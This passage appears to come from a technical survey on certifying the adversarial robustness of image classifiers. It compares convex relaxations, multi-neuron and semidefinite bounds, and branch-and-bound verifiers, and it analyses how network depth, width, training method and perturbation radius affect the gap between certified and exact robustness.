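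Their own results for certified training at larger radii don't fit it. At a radius of 0.3, the LP removes 95% of the gap and leaves 0.32 points. The linear bound fails to certify 17% of the robust images at this radius, compared with fewer than 1% for the LP. On this network, nearly all the looseness came from the approximate method and almost none from the triangle relaxation.

Salman and colleagues acknowledge that the relative improvement is large at these radii, but they say it amounts to only 4 to 7 percentage points and that errors there are so high that a tight LP is less useful. This is a fair point about these networks, since the one trained at 0.3 misclassifies 39% of unperturbed digits, which is poor for MNIST.

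But errors need not be that high at a radius of 0.3. Gowal and colleagues' interval-trained network had an exact error of at most 8.05% at the same radius. Its interval error was only 0.16 points higher, so an LP could have removed very little. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the published one: the relaxation is the main obstacle on networks trained without regard to a verifier's bound. After certified training, the relaxation may or may not be the main obstacle, but the remaining gap is small either way.

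The original results include a row for ADV-MLP-A, which Salman and colleagues list as an adversarially trained perceptron with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and an exact error between 14.36% and 30.81% at ε = 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues give exactly the same limits for their 500-neuron network, but describe it as trained with a semidefinite bound. The two are almost certainly the same network, so the row shouldn't count as evidence about adversarial training.

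### Tighter constraints on one neuron

The triangle depends only on a neuron's total input $z$ and ignores how the separate inputs add up to it. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, took the convex hull of a neuron's output together with all its separate inputs, each within its own interval. For $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ this gives two upper limits instead of one:

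$$h_1 \le x_1 + ε, \qquad h_1 \le x_2 + ε.$$

The top edge of the triangle, $h_1 \le (x_1 + x_2)/2 + ε$, is the average of the limits $x_1 + ε$ and $x_2 + ε$, so it is weaker than the two together. For $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ the limits are $x_1 + ε$ and $ε - x_2$. Adding $h_1 \le x_2 + ε$ to $h_2 \le ε - x_2$ gives $h_1 + h_2 \le 2ε$, which is the exact maximum. The certified radius rises from 0.4 to 0.6, even though the method still relaxes each neuron separately. Methods that relax one neuron at a time are therefore bounded by the LP only if they describe each neuron by its total input.

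In general, suppose that a neuron has weights $w_i$ and that its inputs $x_i$ lie in known intervals. Let $p_i$ be the end of the interval that makes $z$ smaller and $q_i$ the end that makes it larger. For a set $S$ of inputs, let $Z(S)$ be the value of $z$ when the inputs in $S$ are at $p_i$ and all the others at $q_i$. The upper limits are

$$h \;\le\; Z(S)\,\frac{x_k - p_k}{q_k - p_k} \;+\; \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,(x_i - p_i),$$

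one for every set $S$ and further input $k$ such that $Z(S) \ge 0$ but $Z$ becomes negative when $k$ joins the set. Together with $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$, they describe the hull completely.

A neuron with 100 inputs can have about $5 \times 10^{30}$ of these limits, too many to list, but the solver needs only a few. For any candidate solution, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues can find the most violated limit in time proportional to the number of inputs. They use this search in a cutting-plane method, OptC2V, which solves the ordinary LP, adds the most violated limit for each neuron, and solves again, for three rounds. A faster version, FastC2V, uses the same search to replace the upper line in DeepPoly, so it needs no LP solver.

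The new limits aren't always tighter than the triangle on their own. They assume that the inputs can take any combination of values in their intervals, but a verifier may already have a narrower interval for $z$. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which leaving out that interval makes the new relaxation looser than the ordinary LP. Keeping the triangle's constraints as well fixes this.

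### Relaxing several neurons together

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, relax groups of neurons jointly. Their worked example happens to contain the same pair of neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. For a group of $k$ neurons, their verifier, kPoly, does the following:

1. It computes bounds on the sums and differences of the neurons' inputs, in addition to the interval of each input. A pair has 8 such constraints and a group of three has 26.
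2. It splits the resulting region into $2^k$ cases according to which neurons are active. Every ReLU is linear within a case.
3. It computes the convex hull of all the cases and adds the hull's constraints to the LP.

For the pair in the example, the bounds on sums and differences exactly describe the diamond of possible inputs. kPoly therefore obtains the constraint the LP lacked, $h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + ε$, which gives the exact maximum.

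The effect builds up over many layers. Singh and colleagues passed a ball of radius 0.015 through an MNIST network with layers of 200 neurons and computed the volume of the box around its ten outputs. The volume was $4.5 \times 10^{14}$ when they relaxed each neuron separately, $5.1 \times 10^{7}$ with pairs and $3.0 \times 10^{5}$ with groups of three. Because the volume is the product of ten interval widths, these ratios mean that the typical interval for one class score became about 5 times narrower with pairs and 8 times narrower with groups of three.

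Computing exact hulls is slow, which limits the number of groups. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) approximates the hulls instead. On a sample of groups of three, the approximation was about 200 times faster than the exact computation and enclosed a few percent more volume. Both enclosed about a third as much volume as separate triangles did. The time saved allows PRIMA to use many overlapping groups of three, which Müller and colleagues found more effective than larger groups.

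### Semidefinite relaxation

Another approach describes a ReLU's output $h$ as the only number that satisfies $h \ge 0$, $h \ge z$ and $h(h - z) = 0$. A semidefinite relaxation treats each product of two variables as a separate unknown and collects these unknowns in a matrix. True products would give a matrix of rank 1, but the relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which ensures that squares are never negative. Since the matrix has an entry for every pair of neurons, the relaxation can capture interactions that are lost when each neuron is bounded by its own triangle.

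The two-neuron network shows the benefit. Write $s = h_1 + h_2$ and $d = h_1 - h_2$. Adding the equations $h_1^2 = h_1 z_1$ and $h_2^2 = h_2 z_2$ and rearranging gives

$$(s - x_1)^2 + (d - x_2)^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 2ε^2.$$

So $s \le x_1 + \sqrt{2}\,ε \le 2.42\,ε$. This argument uses only squares and products, so the semidefinite relaxation can reproduce it, though in this example the relaxation can't prove a tighter bound. The certified radius is about 0.50, halfway between the LP's 0.4 and the exact 0.6.

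Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, proposed such a relaxation for arbitrary ReLU networks. They report that it is tighter than earlier relaxations and gives meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without regard to it. Salman and colleagues point out that the LP can still be tighter when a layer has only one neuron.

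The 500-neuron network with the disputed label gives a rough idea of how much a semidefinite bound can recover. The linear bound gives an error of 67.50%, the full LP gives 60.14%, and the semidefinite bound that Tjeng and colleagues cite gives 34.77%. The semidefinite bound therefore lowers the error by 33 points, compared with 7 for the LP. However, the network was trained to minimise the semidefinite bound, which gives that bound a large advantage over the others.

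Long running times have limited the method's use. Müller and colleagues left a later semidefinite verifier, SDP-FO, out of their comparison because it takes many hours per image and certifies less than branching does.

### How much the tighter relaxations recover

Tjandraatmadja et al., Singh et al. and Müller et al. tested their verifiers on several of the same networks, always using the first 1,000 test images. DiffAI, in the table below, is an early form of certified training. The last column counts the images on which an attack found no misclassification.

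| Network, training and radius | DeepPoly | LP | FastC2V | OptC2V | kPoly | PRIMA | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100, ordinary, 0.026 | 160 | 201 | 279 | 429 | 441 | 510 | 842 |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 100, ordinary, 0.026 | 182 | 223 | 269 | 384 | 369 | 428 | 820 |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 200, ordinary, 0.015 | 292 | 344 | 477 | 601 | 574 | 690 | 901 |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200, ordinary, 0.015 | 259 | 307 | 392 | 528 | 506 | 624 | 911 |
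| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, adversarial, 2/255 | 359 | 373 | 390 | 398 | 399 | 446 | 482 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, DiffAI, 0.3 | 652 | 743 | 691 | 771 | 736 | 775 | 804 |

These results include no exact answers, so the attack limit has to replace the true number of robust images. This can only make the gaps larger, so the calculated share of a gap that a better solver removes is a minimum.

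Solving the LP removes at least 6% to 11% of DeepPoly's gap on the first five networks, and at least 60% on the network with certified training. This resembles the pattern in Salman and colleagues' results. The 60% is uncertain because Singh and colleagues' own version of DeepPoly certified 711 images on that network rather than 652, and using that count would lower the figure to about a third.

The tighter relaxations close a substantial part of the gap that the LP leaves. OptC2V closes at least 23% to 46% of it, depending on the network, and PRIMA closes at least 34% to 67%. On the ordinarily trained networks, though, even PRIMA leaves undecided 211 to 392 images that the attack couldn't break, some of which may not be robust.

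FastC2V certifies more images than the LP on the first five networks, even though it solves its relaxation only approximately. On the first network it took 9 seconds per image, compared with 50 for the LP. Solving a tight relaxation approximately can thus be better than solving a loose one exactly. The exception is the DiffAI network, where the accuracy of the solution seems to matter more than the choice of relaxation.

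Some of the gains for kPoly and PRIMA come from an exact mixed-integer encoding rather than from relaxing neurons together. Both used it on the fully connected networks to tighten the intervals of the second hidden layer, and PRIMA also used it for some neurons near the end of the convolutional networks. Singh and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison on 100 images and a small convolutional MNIST network. Their verifier certified 20 images with a separate triangle relaxation for each neuron and 35 with joint constraints on groups of neurons. It certified 34 when the groups were random, so the choice of groups hardly mattered.

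On a CIFAR-10 residual network with Wong–Kolter training, DeepPoly certified 243 images, and the tighter methods certified only slightly more, with 245 for kPoly and 249 for PRIMA. The attack limit for this network is 290, the number of images it classifies correctly, so the limit doesn't show how many more images are robust.

### Branching

Branching isn't subject to the LP's limit, because each split replaces a neuron's triangle with an exact equation. Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA with β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that runs on graphics cards. Because β-CROWN is complete, they limited it to running times similar to PRIMA's.

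On the adversarially trained network in the table, β-CROWN certified 462 images at an average of 26 seconds each. PRIMA certified 446, and the LP certified 373. At most 482 images are robust, so branching closed at least 82% of the gap the LP left. On the DiffAI network, β-CROWN certified 773 images and PRIMA certified 775.

Neither PRIMA nor β-CROWN was better on every network. Müller and colleagues also compared them on 100 images with two more CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. On the first, which combined ordinary and adversarial training, PRIMA certified 57 images and β-CROWN 43, out of at most 69 that could be robust. On the second, a larger network with adversarial training only, β-CROWN certified 46 and PRIMA 43. Attacks showed that at most 83 images were robust on this network, so both methods may have missed nearly half of the robust images.

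A verifier can also use tighter relaxations inside branch-and-bound. Tighter bounds settle more cases without further splits, but each takes longer to compute. De Palma and colleagues built two solvers for the tightened single-neuron relaxation to shorten that time. One, Active Set, starts with the ordinary LP's constraints and gradually adds the most violated constraints from the tighter relaxation. Both solvers work on the dual problem, so they can stop at any moment and still return a valid bound. On graphics cards, they produced better bounds than a commercial solver in about a tenth of the time. Their branch-and-bound method uses looser bounds for easy cases and switches to tighter ones when these are expected to save time overall.

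Splitting the input region instead of the neurons tightens the semidefinite relaxation as well as the LP, as Anderson and colleagues proved.

### What no convex relaxation can do

Without branching, relaxing neurons in groups larger than pairs and triples can't remove the whole gap for every network, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. Even a relaxation that computes the exact convex hull of each whole layer can have an arbitrarily large error. The proofs are machine-checked in Lean.

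Their introductory example has two inputs between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5),$$

and the rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$. The inputs $(-1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ lead to $u = (2, 0)$ and $u = (0, 2)$. No input leads to the midpoint, $u = (1, 1)$, because $u_1 + u_2$ is at most 1 whenever both neurons are active. The true minimum of the output is 1. But a convex set that contains two points must contain their midpoint, where the output is 0, so the relaxation can't prove a bound above 0. Constraints on later layers can't exclude the midpoint either. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the error from 1 to 1,000.

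Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't solve the problem, even if a method computes exact hulls over blocks that span 99% of a network's depth. We can separate the two halves of the example with layers that copy their input, adding enough of them that no block covers both halves. The method then fails in the same way. Only a hull of the entire network is guaranteed to be exact, and computing it is as hard as exact verification.

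Mao and colleagues also found an advantage for relaxations that link neurons. Many different networks can compute the same function, and some are easier to bound than others. Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that no ReLU network computing the larger of two inputs on a square has exact triangle bounds. Mao and colleagues showed that using hulls of whole layers gives exact bounds for at least one network computing each continuous piecewise linear function. Their proof builds that network by adding layers that clip the output to its true range, so one would have to know that range already to use the method in practice.

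A much weaker relaxation is enough for the larger of two inputs, which the network $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ computes. On the unit square, its output never exceeds 1, but the triangle relaxation allows values up to 1.5. Adding the constraint $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2$ lowers the bound to 1. Mao and colleagues count this as a multi-neuron constraint because their network stores $x_2$ in a second neuron, but it is also one of the constraints that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derive for a single neuron with separate inputs. So Baader and colleagues' impossibility result applies to the triangle relaxation but not to every method that relaxes neurons one at a time.

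These theorems concern networks constructed to make a relaxation fail, so they don't predict the size of the error on trained networks. They do imply that a verifier based on a fixed convex relaxation can't be complete without some form of splitting. Mao and colleagues proved that branch-and-bound never needs more cases to compute exact bounds with whole-layer hulls than with separate triangles. They also give an example where it needs exponentially fewer than with DeepPoly. Their comparison assumes the worst order of splits and requires splitting until the bounds are certain to be exact. A practical verifier stops as soon as the margin's lower bound is positive, so its savings could be quite different. MN-BaB, the complete verifier in *CTBENCH*, already combines branching with multi-neuron constraints.

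## Depth and width

Each layer that a verifier relaxes can add looseness, and loose bounds on one layer widen the bounds on the next, so the gap between certified and exact answers should grow with depth. A wider layer has more neurons whose errors can add up. Exact comparisons by depth cover only tiny networks, and the evidence for larger ones relies on attacks.

### Exact distances on two small networks

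The earlier finding that certificates reach less than half the true distance after ordinary training comes from two MNIST perceptrons with 20 neurons per layer, for which Weng and colleagues report separate figures. For each of 100 test images, they picked a wrong class at random and used Reluplex to find the nearest image that the network assigns to that class. They then computed the largest radius at which each incomplete verifier could rule that class out. An image assigned to another wrong class may be closer, so these distances can exceed those defined earlier, but the certified and exact figures in each row refer to the same class.

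| Network | Fast-Lin | LP | Exact | Attack | LP as share of exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 41% |
| 3 layers of 20 | 0.0229 | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 36% |

Adding a layer reduced the exact distance by 12% and the LP's certified radius by 23%. Fast-Lip, a cruder method, bounds how steeply the margin can change inside the ball and divides the margin by that bound. With the extra layer, the radius it certifies fell from 35% to 21% of the exact distance. Tjeng and colleagues verified the same two networks with mixed-integer programming and also report a larger gap on the deeper one.

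The two papers seem to count layers differently. Tjeng and colleagues describe the networks as having two and three hidden layers, but in Weng and colleagues' notation an $m$-layer network has $m - 1$ hidden layers. The smaller count fits the results better. On the shallower network, recomputing every neuron's interval with LPs gave the same radius as solving only the final LP. This is expected with one hidden layer, because interval arithmetic already gives exact intervals there. On the deeper network, recomputing the intervals raised the radius from 0.0241 to 0.0246.

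Any comparison without exact answers can mislead, because the attack's error can differ between networks. The attack column shows that it overestimated the distance by 4% on the shallower network and by 19% on the deeper one. Measured against exact distances, the extra layer widens the LP's gap from 59% to 64% of the distance. Measured against the attack's distances, the gap appears to widen from 60% to 70%, nearly twice the increase.

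That caution applies to Weng and colleagues' larger networks, where they could compare certificates only with attacks. On MNIST networks with layers of 1,024 neurons, Fast-Lin's certified radius was 24% of the attack distance with two layers, 15% with three and 6% with four. The attack can't explain the fall from three to four layers, because the certified radius itself dropped from 0.0222 to 0.0082 while the attack distance fell only slightly.

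In the same figures, Fast-Lin certified a radius of 0.031 for two-layer networks with either 20 or 1,024 neurons per layer, but the attack distance rose from 0.081 for the narrow network to 0.129 for the wide one. Either the wide network is more robust and the certificate reflects none of the improvement, or the attack works less well on it.

### Perceptrons with two and nine hidden layers

Salman and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison. They trained MNIST perceptrons with 100 neurons per layer and either two or nine hidden layers, using ordinary, adversarial and Wong–Kolter training. The two robust methods used a radius of 0.1. For ten test images, they searched for the largest radius $r_{\text{LP}}$ that the full LP could certify and the smallest radius $r_{\text{PGD}}$ at which PGD succeeded. They define the gap for an image as

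$$\frac{r_{\text{PGD}} - r_{\text{LP}}}{r_{\text{PGD}}},$$

which is one minus the radius ratio, with the attack in place of the exact distance.

| Training | Hidden layers | Mean LP radius | Mean PGD radius | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0281 | 45.6% |
| Ordinary | 9 | 0.0142 | 0.0314 | 57.0% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 0.0438 | 0.0812 | 33.0% |
| Adversarial | 9 | 0.0254 | 0.0946 | 64.0% |
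| Wong–Kolter | 2 | 0.0853 | 0.1181 | 21.3% |
| Wong–Kolter | 9 | 0.0740 | 0.1039 | 26.3% |

The gap widened with depth under all three training methods, but by very different amounts. After adversarial training it nearly doubled, mainly because the certified radius fell by 42%. This increase is probably real, because if the true radius ratio had stayed the same, PGD would have to overestimate the distance on the nine-layer network by a factor of about two, far more than the 19% error in the exact comparison.

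The result for ordinary training is less certain. The certified radius fell by 10% and the PGD radius rose by 11%, so about half of the widening comes from the rise in the PGD radius. An error of the size seen on the small network could account for that half.

Depth made little difference after Wong–Kolter training. Both mean radii fell by 12% to 13%, so their ratio barely changed (72% and 71%). The median gap rose by five points, but the search for the LP radius stopped once it was within 5% of the linear bound's radius, and this tolerance alone amounts to about three and a half points.

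Ten images is also a very small sample. For the two-layer adversarially trained network, the median gap is 33%, but the mean radii imply a gap of 46%. Each row describes a single trained network, so the table doesn't show how much the gap would vary across training runs of the same architecture.

### Convolutional networks

Salman and colleagues ran the same search on convolutional networks. In their width series, a factor $k$ multiplies the number of filters in both convolutional layers and the size of the fully connected layers. In their depth series, $k = 1$ gives two convolutional layers and $k = 2$ gives four. The table shows the median gap for the full LP, including for untrained networks with random weights.

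| Dataset and series | $k$ | Ordinary | Adversarial | Wong–Kolter | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width | 1 | 52.7% | 37.6% | 30.6% | 62.2% |
| MNIST, width | 2 | 60.4% | 42.0% | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| MNIST, width | 4 | 63.1% | 55.2% | 29.3% | 75.5% |
| MNIST, width | 8 | 69.4% | 55.6% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, width | 1 | 39.4% | 42.2% | 32.4% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10, width | 2 | 52.5% | 25.5% | 39.8% | 46.1% |
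| CIFAR-10, width | 4 | 33.0% | 43.2% | 39.7% | 68.1% |
| MNIST, depth | 1 | 55.4% | 35.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% |
| MNIST, depth | 2 | 78.7% | 36.3% | – | – |

On MNIST, making the network eight times as wide increased the gap by 17 to 18 points after ordinary and adversarial training. In the perceptrons with nine hidden layers, going from 100 to 500 neurons per layer also increased the gap, from 57% to 63% after ordinary training and from 64% to 79% after adversarial training. After Wong–Kolter training, the gap shows no trend with width.

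The MNIST pattern does not hold on CIFAR-10. As width increases, the gap rises and then falls after ordinary training, but falls and then rises after adversarial training. With ten images per network, these changes may be noise, and so may some of the MNIST trend. Only the untrained networks have gaps that rise steadily with width on both datasets.

The depth pair contradicts the perceptron results. Among the perceptrons, depth had its largest effect after adversarial training, but doubling the number of convolutional layers left the gap after adversarial training almost unchanged, at 36%. After ordinary training the gap rose from 55% to 79%. PGD can't explain that rise, because its mean radius barely changed (0.045 and 0.043) while the certified radius fell by more than half. The deeper network in this pair also has a fully connected layer twice as wide, so the comparison doesn't isolate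 the effect of depth.

### Intervals at random initialisation

For interval bounds, a precise theory describes how network depth and width affect propagation tightness (τ), at least before training starts. Propagation tightness is the width of the smallest possible output box divided by the width of the interval box.

A simple network without ReLUs shows why depth matters so much. Each layer applies the weight matrix from the two-neuron example, with rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Two layers double each input, so the true range is $\pm 2ε$, while interval propagation gives $\pm 4ε$. After four layers, the true range is $\pm 4ε$ and the interval bound is $\pm 16ε$. Every two layers halve τ, which reaches 1/32 after ten.

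Mao and colleagues proved that random weights have a similar effect. Suppose a linear network has one hidden layer of $n$ neurons and independent Gaussian weights with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_1$ in the first layer and $\sigma_2$ in the second. An input reaches an output by $n$ routes, and route $k$ contributes the product $a_k$ of its two weights.

Interval propagation adds up the sizes of these contributions. The average size of a standard Gaussian number is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so

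$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{k} |a_k| = \frac{2}{\pi}\,\sigma_1 \sigma_2\, n.$$

In the real network the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. For fixed first-layer weights, their sum is Gaussian with a standard deviation close to $\sigma_1\sigma_2\sqrt{n}$ when $n$ is large, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\sum_{k} a_k\Big| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma_1 \sigma_2 \sqrt{n}.$$

Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the tightness. The exact formula uses the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions:

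$$\tau(n) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n+1}{2}\right)}{n\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n}{2}\right)} \approx \frac{1.25}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

A single hidden neuron gives τ = 1, because there is only one route, so nothing can cancel. With 100 neurons τ is 0.125, and with 500 it is about 0.056, so the interval box is on average about 18 times as wide as it needs to be. This τ is a ratio of average widths, which can differ from the average of the ratios.

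For a network with $L$ layers of weights, whose narrowest hidden layer has $n_{\min}$ neurons, Mao and colleagues obtain

$$\tau \le \tau(n_{\min})^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor}.$$

Grouping the layers into pairs shows why. Within each pair, cancellation makes the true weights on average $\tau(n)$ times the interval weights, where $n$ is the width of the layer between them. The pairs are independent, so these factors multiply. Cancellation between pairs can only shrink the true box further, so the formula gives an upper limit on τ. For linear networks shaped like the width-100 perceptrons in Salman and colleagues' experiment, the limit drops from 0.125 with two hidden layers (three layers of weights) to 0.00003 with nine (ten layers of weights).

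Adding depth therefore reduces τ far more than adding width does. Quadrupling the width halves τ, while adding two layers of 500 neurons divides the limit by 18. Changing the scale of the initial weights doesn't affect τ.

ReLUs slightly weaken the effect. About half of the hidden neurons are inactive at any given input, so there are half as many paths to cancel, and τ in a wide two-layer network is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Mao and colleagues' simulations gave factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one. They also measured τ in untrained versions of a seven-layer convolutional architecture for CIFAR-10, where it fell with width and depth at the kinds of rate predicted. These results are among those with Lean proofs.

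### Linear bounds and the LP

This cancellation does not affect linear bounds. In a network without ReLUs, backward substitution multiplies all the weight matrices before taking any absolute values, so linear bounds are exact at every depth. The LP is also exact. Any loss from depth or width in these methods must therefore come from unstable neurons.

A rough calculation shows how width contributes. Suppose one hidden layer feeds an output $\sum_k v_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_k)$, and neuron $k$ has input range $[l_k, u_k]$. Fast-Lin uses parallel upper and lower lines, so its two linear bounds on the output are a constant distance apart:

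$$\sum_{k\ \text{unstable}} |v_k|\,\frac{u_k\,|l_k|}{u_k - l_k}.$$

Every term is positive, so the terms don't cancel. With random weights and a fixed radius, the share of unstable neurons does not depend on the width, and the sum grows in proportion to $n$. The real change in the output grows only like $\sqrt{n}$, as before, so the looseness relative to it grows like $\sqrt{n}$. The LP has the same problem because its triangles allow all the unstable neurons to deviate from their true outputs at once. This fits the steady rise in the gap with width on the untrained networks, although it is a scaling argument for one layer and not a theorem about certified radii.

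To explain the effect of depth, Salman and colleagues point to intervals becoming looser from layer to layer, but they don't derive a rate. Comparing their two versions of the LP bound gives an estimate of how much this loosening matters, since only the full version recomputes every neuron's interval. The table shows how much each version raised the mean certified radius above that of the linear bound.

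| Perceptron of width 100 | Final LP only | All intervals recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2 hidden layers | 6% | 12% |
| Ordinary, 9 hidden layers | 5% | 25% |
| Adversarial, 2 hidden layers | 5% | 5% |
| Adversarial, 9 hidden layers | 9% | 31% |

Solving the last step exactly helps by a similar amount at both depths, and the gain is close to the tolerance of the search. Better intervals help much more in the deep networks. Some of the loss with depth therefore comes from the linear method's intervals rather than the triangle relaxation, but the LP's own gap also widened with depth.

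Weng and colleagues' worst-case hardness theorem is of little use here because it uses the total number of neurons, which doesn't distinguish a deep network from a wide one.

### How training changes the effect of size

Interval bounds are nearly exact on some seven-layer networks after interval training, although the theory for random weights would suggest that they are very loose on any deep network. To measure how training and architecture interact, Mao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. With interval training, τ rose with the radius to 0.98, but it barely changed with PGD, so adversarial training does little to offset the looseness that comes from the architecture.

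They then varied depth, using interval training at 2/255 on convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers. Up to 7 layers, τ fell quickly with depth, in line with the theory for random weights. Beyond 7 layers it rose again. The share of training images that interval bounds could certify rose up to 7 layers and then dropped.

Mao and colleagues argue that a deeper network starts with much looser intervals, so training has to restrict its weights more to reduce the interval loss. Up to 7 layers, the extra capacity helps more than the restriction hurts. In deeper networks the restriction dominates, which makes the bounds tighter but the classifier worse. Overfitting can't explain the drop in accuracy, because they measured it on the training images. Deep networks can also be harder to optimise for reasons unrelated to intervals, but that alone would not explain why τ rises.

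Depth therefore has no fixed effect on how tight interval bounds are. With random weights, more layers always lower the limit on τ. After interval training, a 13-layer network can have tighter bounds than a 7-layer one, but only because its training trades more accuracy for tightness.

Width has a different effect from depth. Mao and colleagues trained seven-layer networks from half to 16 times the standard width, again with interval bounds. As width increased, τ gradually fell, meaning the boxes became looser, but the share of training images certified by intervals rose, with diminishing returns. A wider network can therefore have looser boxes and more certificates if its margins are also larger.

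A separate theorem helps explain why trained networks need width. Suppose a layer compresses $d$ inputs into $k$ numbers and the next layer reconstructs the inputs. If the data vary in only $k$ directions, the reconstruction can be exact. Boxes still grow, because those directions are usually not aligned with the pixels. For random directions and large $d$, interval propagation enlarges the box by a factor of about $2k/\pi$ on average, and even the smallest possible box grows by a factor of about $0.8\sqrt{k}$. With $k = 100$, those factors are 64 and 8. If the layer is as wide as the input, the network can copy each pixel, and the box doesn't grow.

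Mao and colleagues also used the complete verifier MN-BaB to check whether wider networks do better on test images. They doubled the width for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet and quadrupled it for MNIST.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Certified, standard width | Certified, wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.10% | 98.23% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 98.20% | 98.32% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 93.26% | 93.35% |
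| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 93.38% | 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.85% | 56.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87% | 62.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84% | 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.17% | 33.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12% | 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.46% | 19.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21% | 21.36% |

The extra width helped in every setting except interval training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where there was a small drop, although they write that it helped in all of them. Most of the gains are below one percentage point. These certificates come from a complete verifier, so they suggest that wider networks are slightly more robust, but they don't measure how many robust images an incomplete verifier would miss.

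Two pairs of networks from Tjeng and colleagues give nearly exact answers for linear bounds after certified training. The smaller network in each pair has two convolutional layers, one fully connected hidden layer and 4,804 ReLUs. The larger has four convolutional layers, two fully connected hidden layers and 48,064 ReLUs. All four had Wong–Kolter training at the radius used for testing.

| Radius | Network | Robust accuracy | Certified by linear bound | Robust images missed | Mean unstable neurons |
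|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Smaller | 95.62% | 94.18% | 1.5% | 121 |
| 0.1 | Larger | 97.26–97.27% | 95.55% | 1.8% | 312 |
| 0.3 | Smaller | 74.21% | 64.97% | 12.5% | 151 |
| 0.3 | Larger | 75.81–75.88% | 58.02% | 23.5% | 576 |

At a radius of 0.1, a tenfold increase in ReLUs had almost no effect on the share of robust images that the linear bound missed. At 0.3, the share nearly doubled, and the larger network had lower certified accuracy even though it was more robust. The larger network is both deeper and wider, so the comparison can't separate the effects of depth and width, and different groups trained the two networks used at 0.3. The counts of unstable neurons are consistent with the calculation for linear bounds, in which looseness depends on the number of unstable neurons, not the total number. Training kept the number of unstable neurons low at 0.1 despite the extra layers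 and neurons, but was less successful at 0.3.

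## Perturbation radius

A larger perturbation radius loosens the verifier's bounds, which tends to widen the accuracy gap. It also leaves fewer robust images that the verifier can fail to certify, which tends to narrow the gap. The gap can therefore shrink even as the bounds get looser.

### How bounds loosen as the ball grows

In the earlier two-neuron example, every quantity was proportional to ε, so the bounds were equally loose at every radius. Adding a bias of 1 to each neuron changes this:

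$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1).$$

As before, $x_1$ and $x_2$ range over $[-ε, ε]$, and the task is to maximize $h_1 + h_2$. Each neuron's input is 1 at the centre of the ball and ranges from $1 - 2ε$ to $1 + 2ε$.

If both neurons are active, the sum is $2x_1 + 2$, which is at most $2 + 2ε$. If only one is active, the sum is at most $1 + 2ε$. The exact maximum is therefore $2 + 2ε$. Interval bounds give each neuron an upper limit of $1 + 2ε$, so their upper bound on the sum is $2 + 4ε$.

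Up to ε = 0.5, neither neuron's input can be negative. Both neurons are stable, the LP uses their exact equations, and its bound is exact. Beyond 0.5, both are unstable, and the top edge of each triangle is

$$h_i \;\le\; \frac{(1 + 2ε)(z_i - 1 + 2ε)}{4ε}.$$

Adding the two limits and using $z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1 + 2$ gives

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; \frac{(1 + 2ε)(2x_1 + 4ε)}{4ε} \;\le\; 1.5 + 3ε.$$

Linear bounds use the same top edges, so they give the same values as the LP here.

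| ε | Exact | LP | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 | 10 |

The interval bound is too high by $2ε$ at every radius, because it ignores the cancellation of $x_2$ whether or not the neurons are stable. The LP's error is zero up to $ε = 0.5$ and then grows as $ε - 0.5$. At very large radii the biases hardly matter, and the interval and LP bounds approach 2 and 1.5 times the exact value, as in the example without biases.

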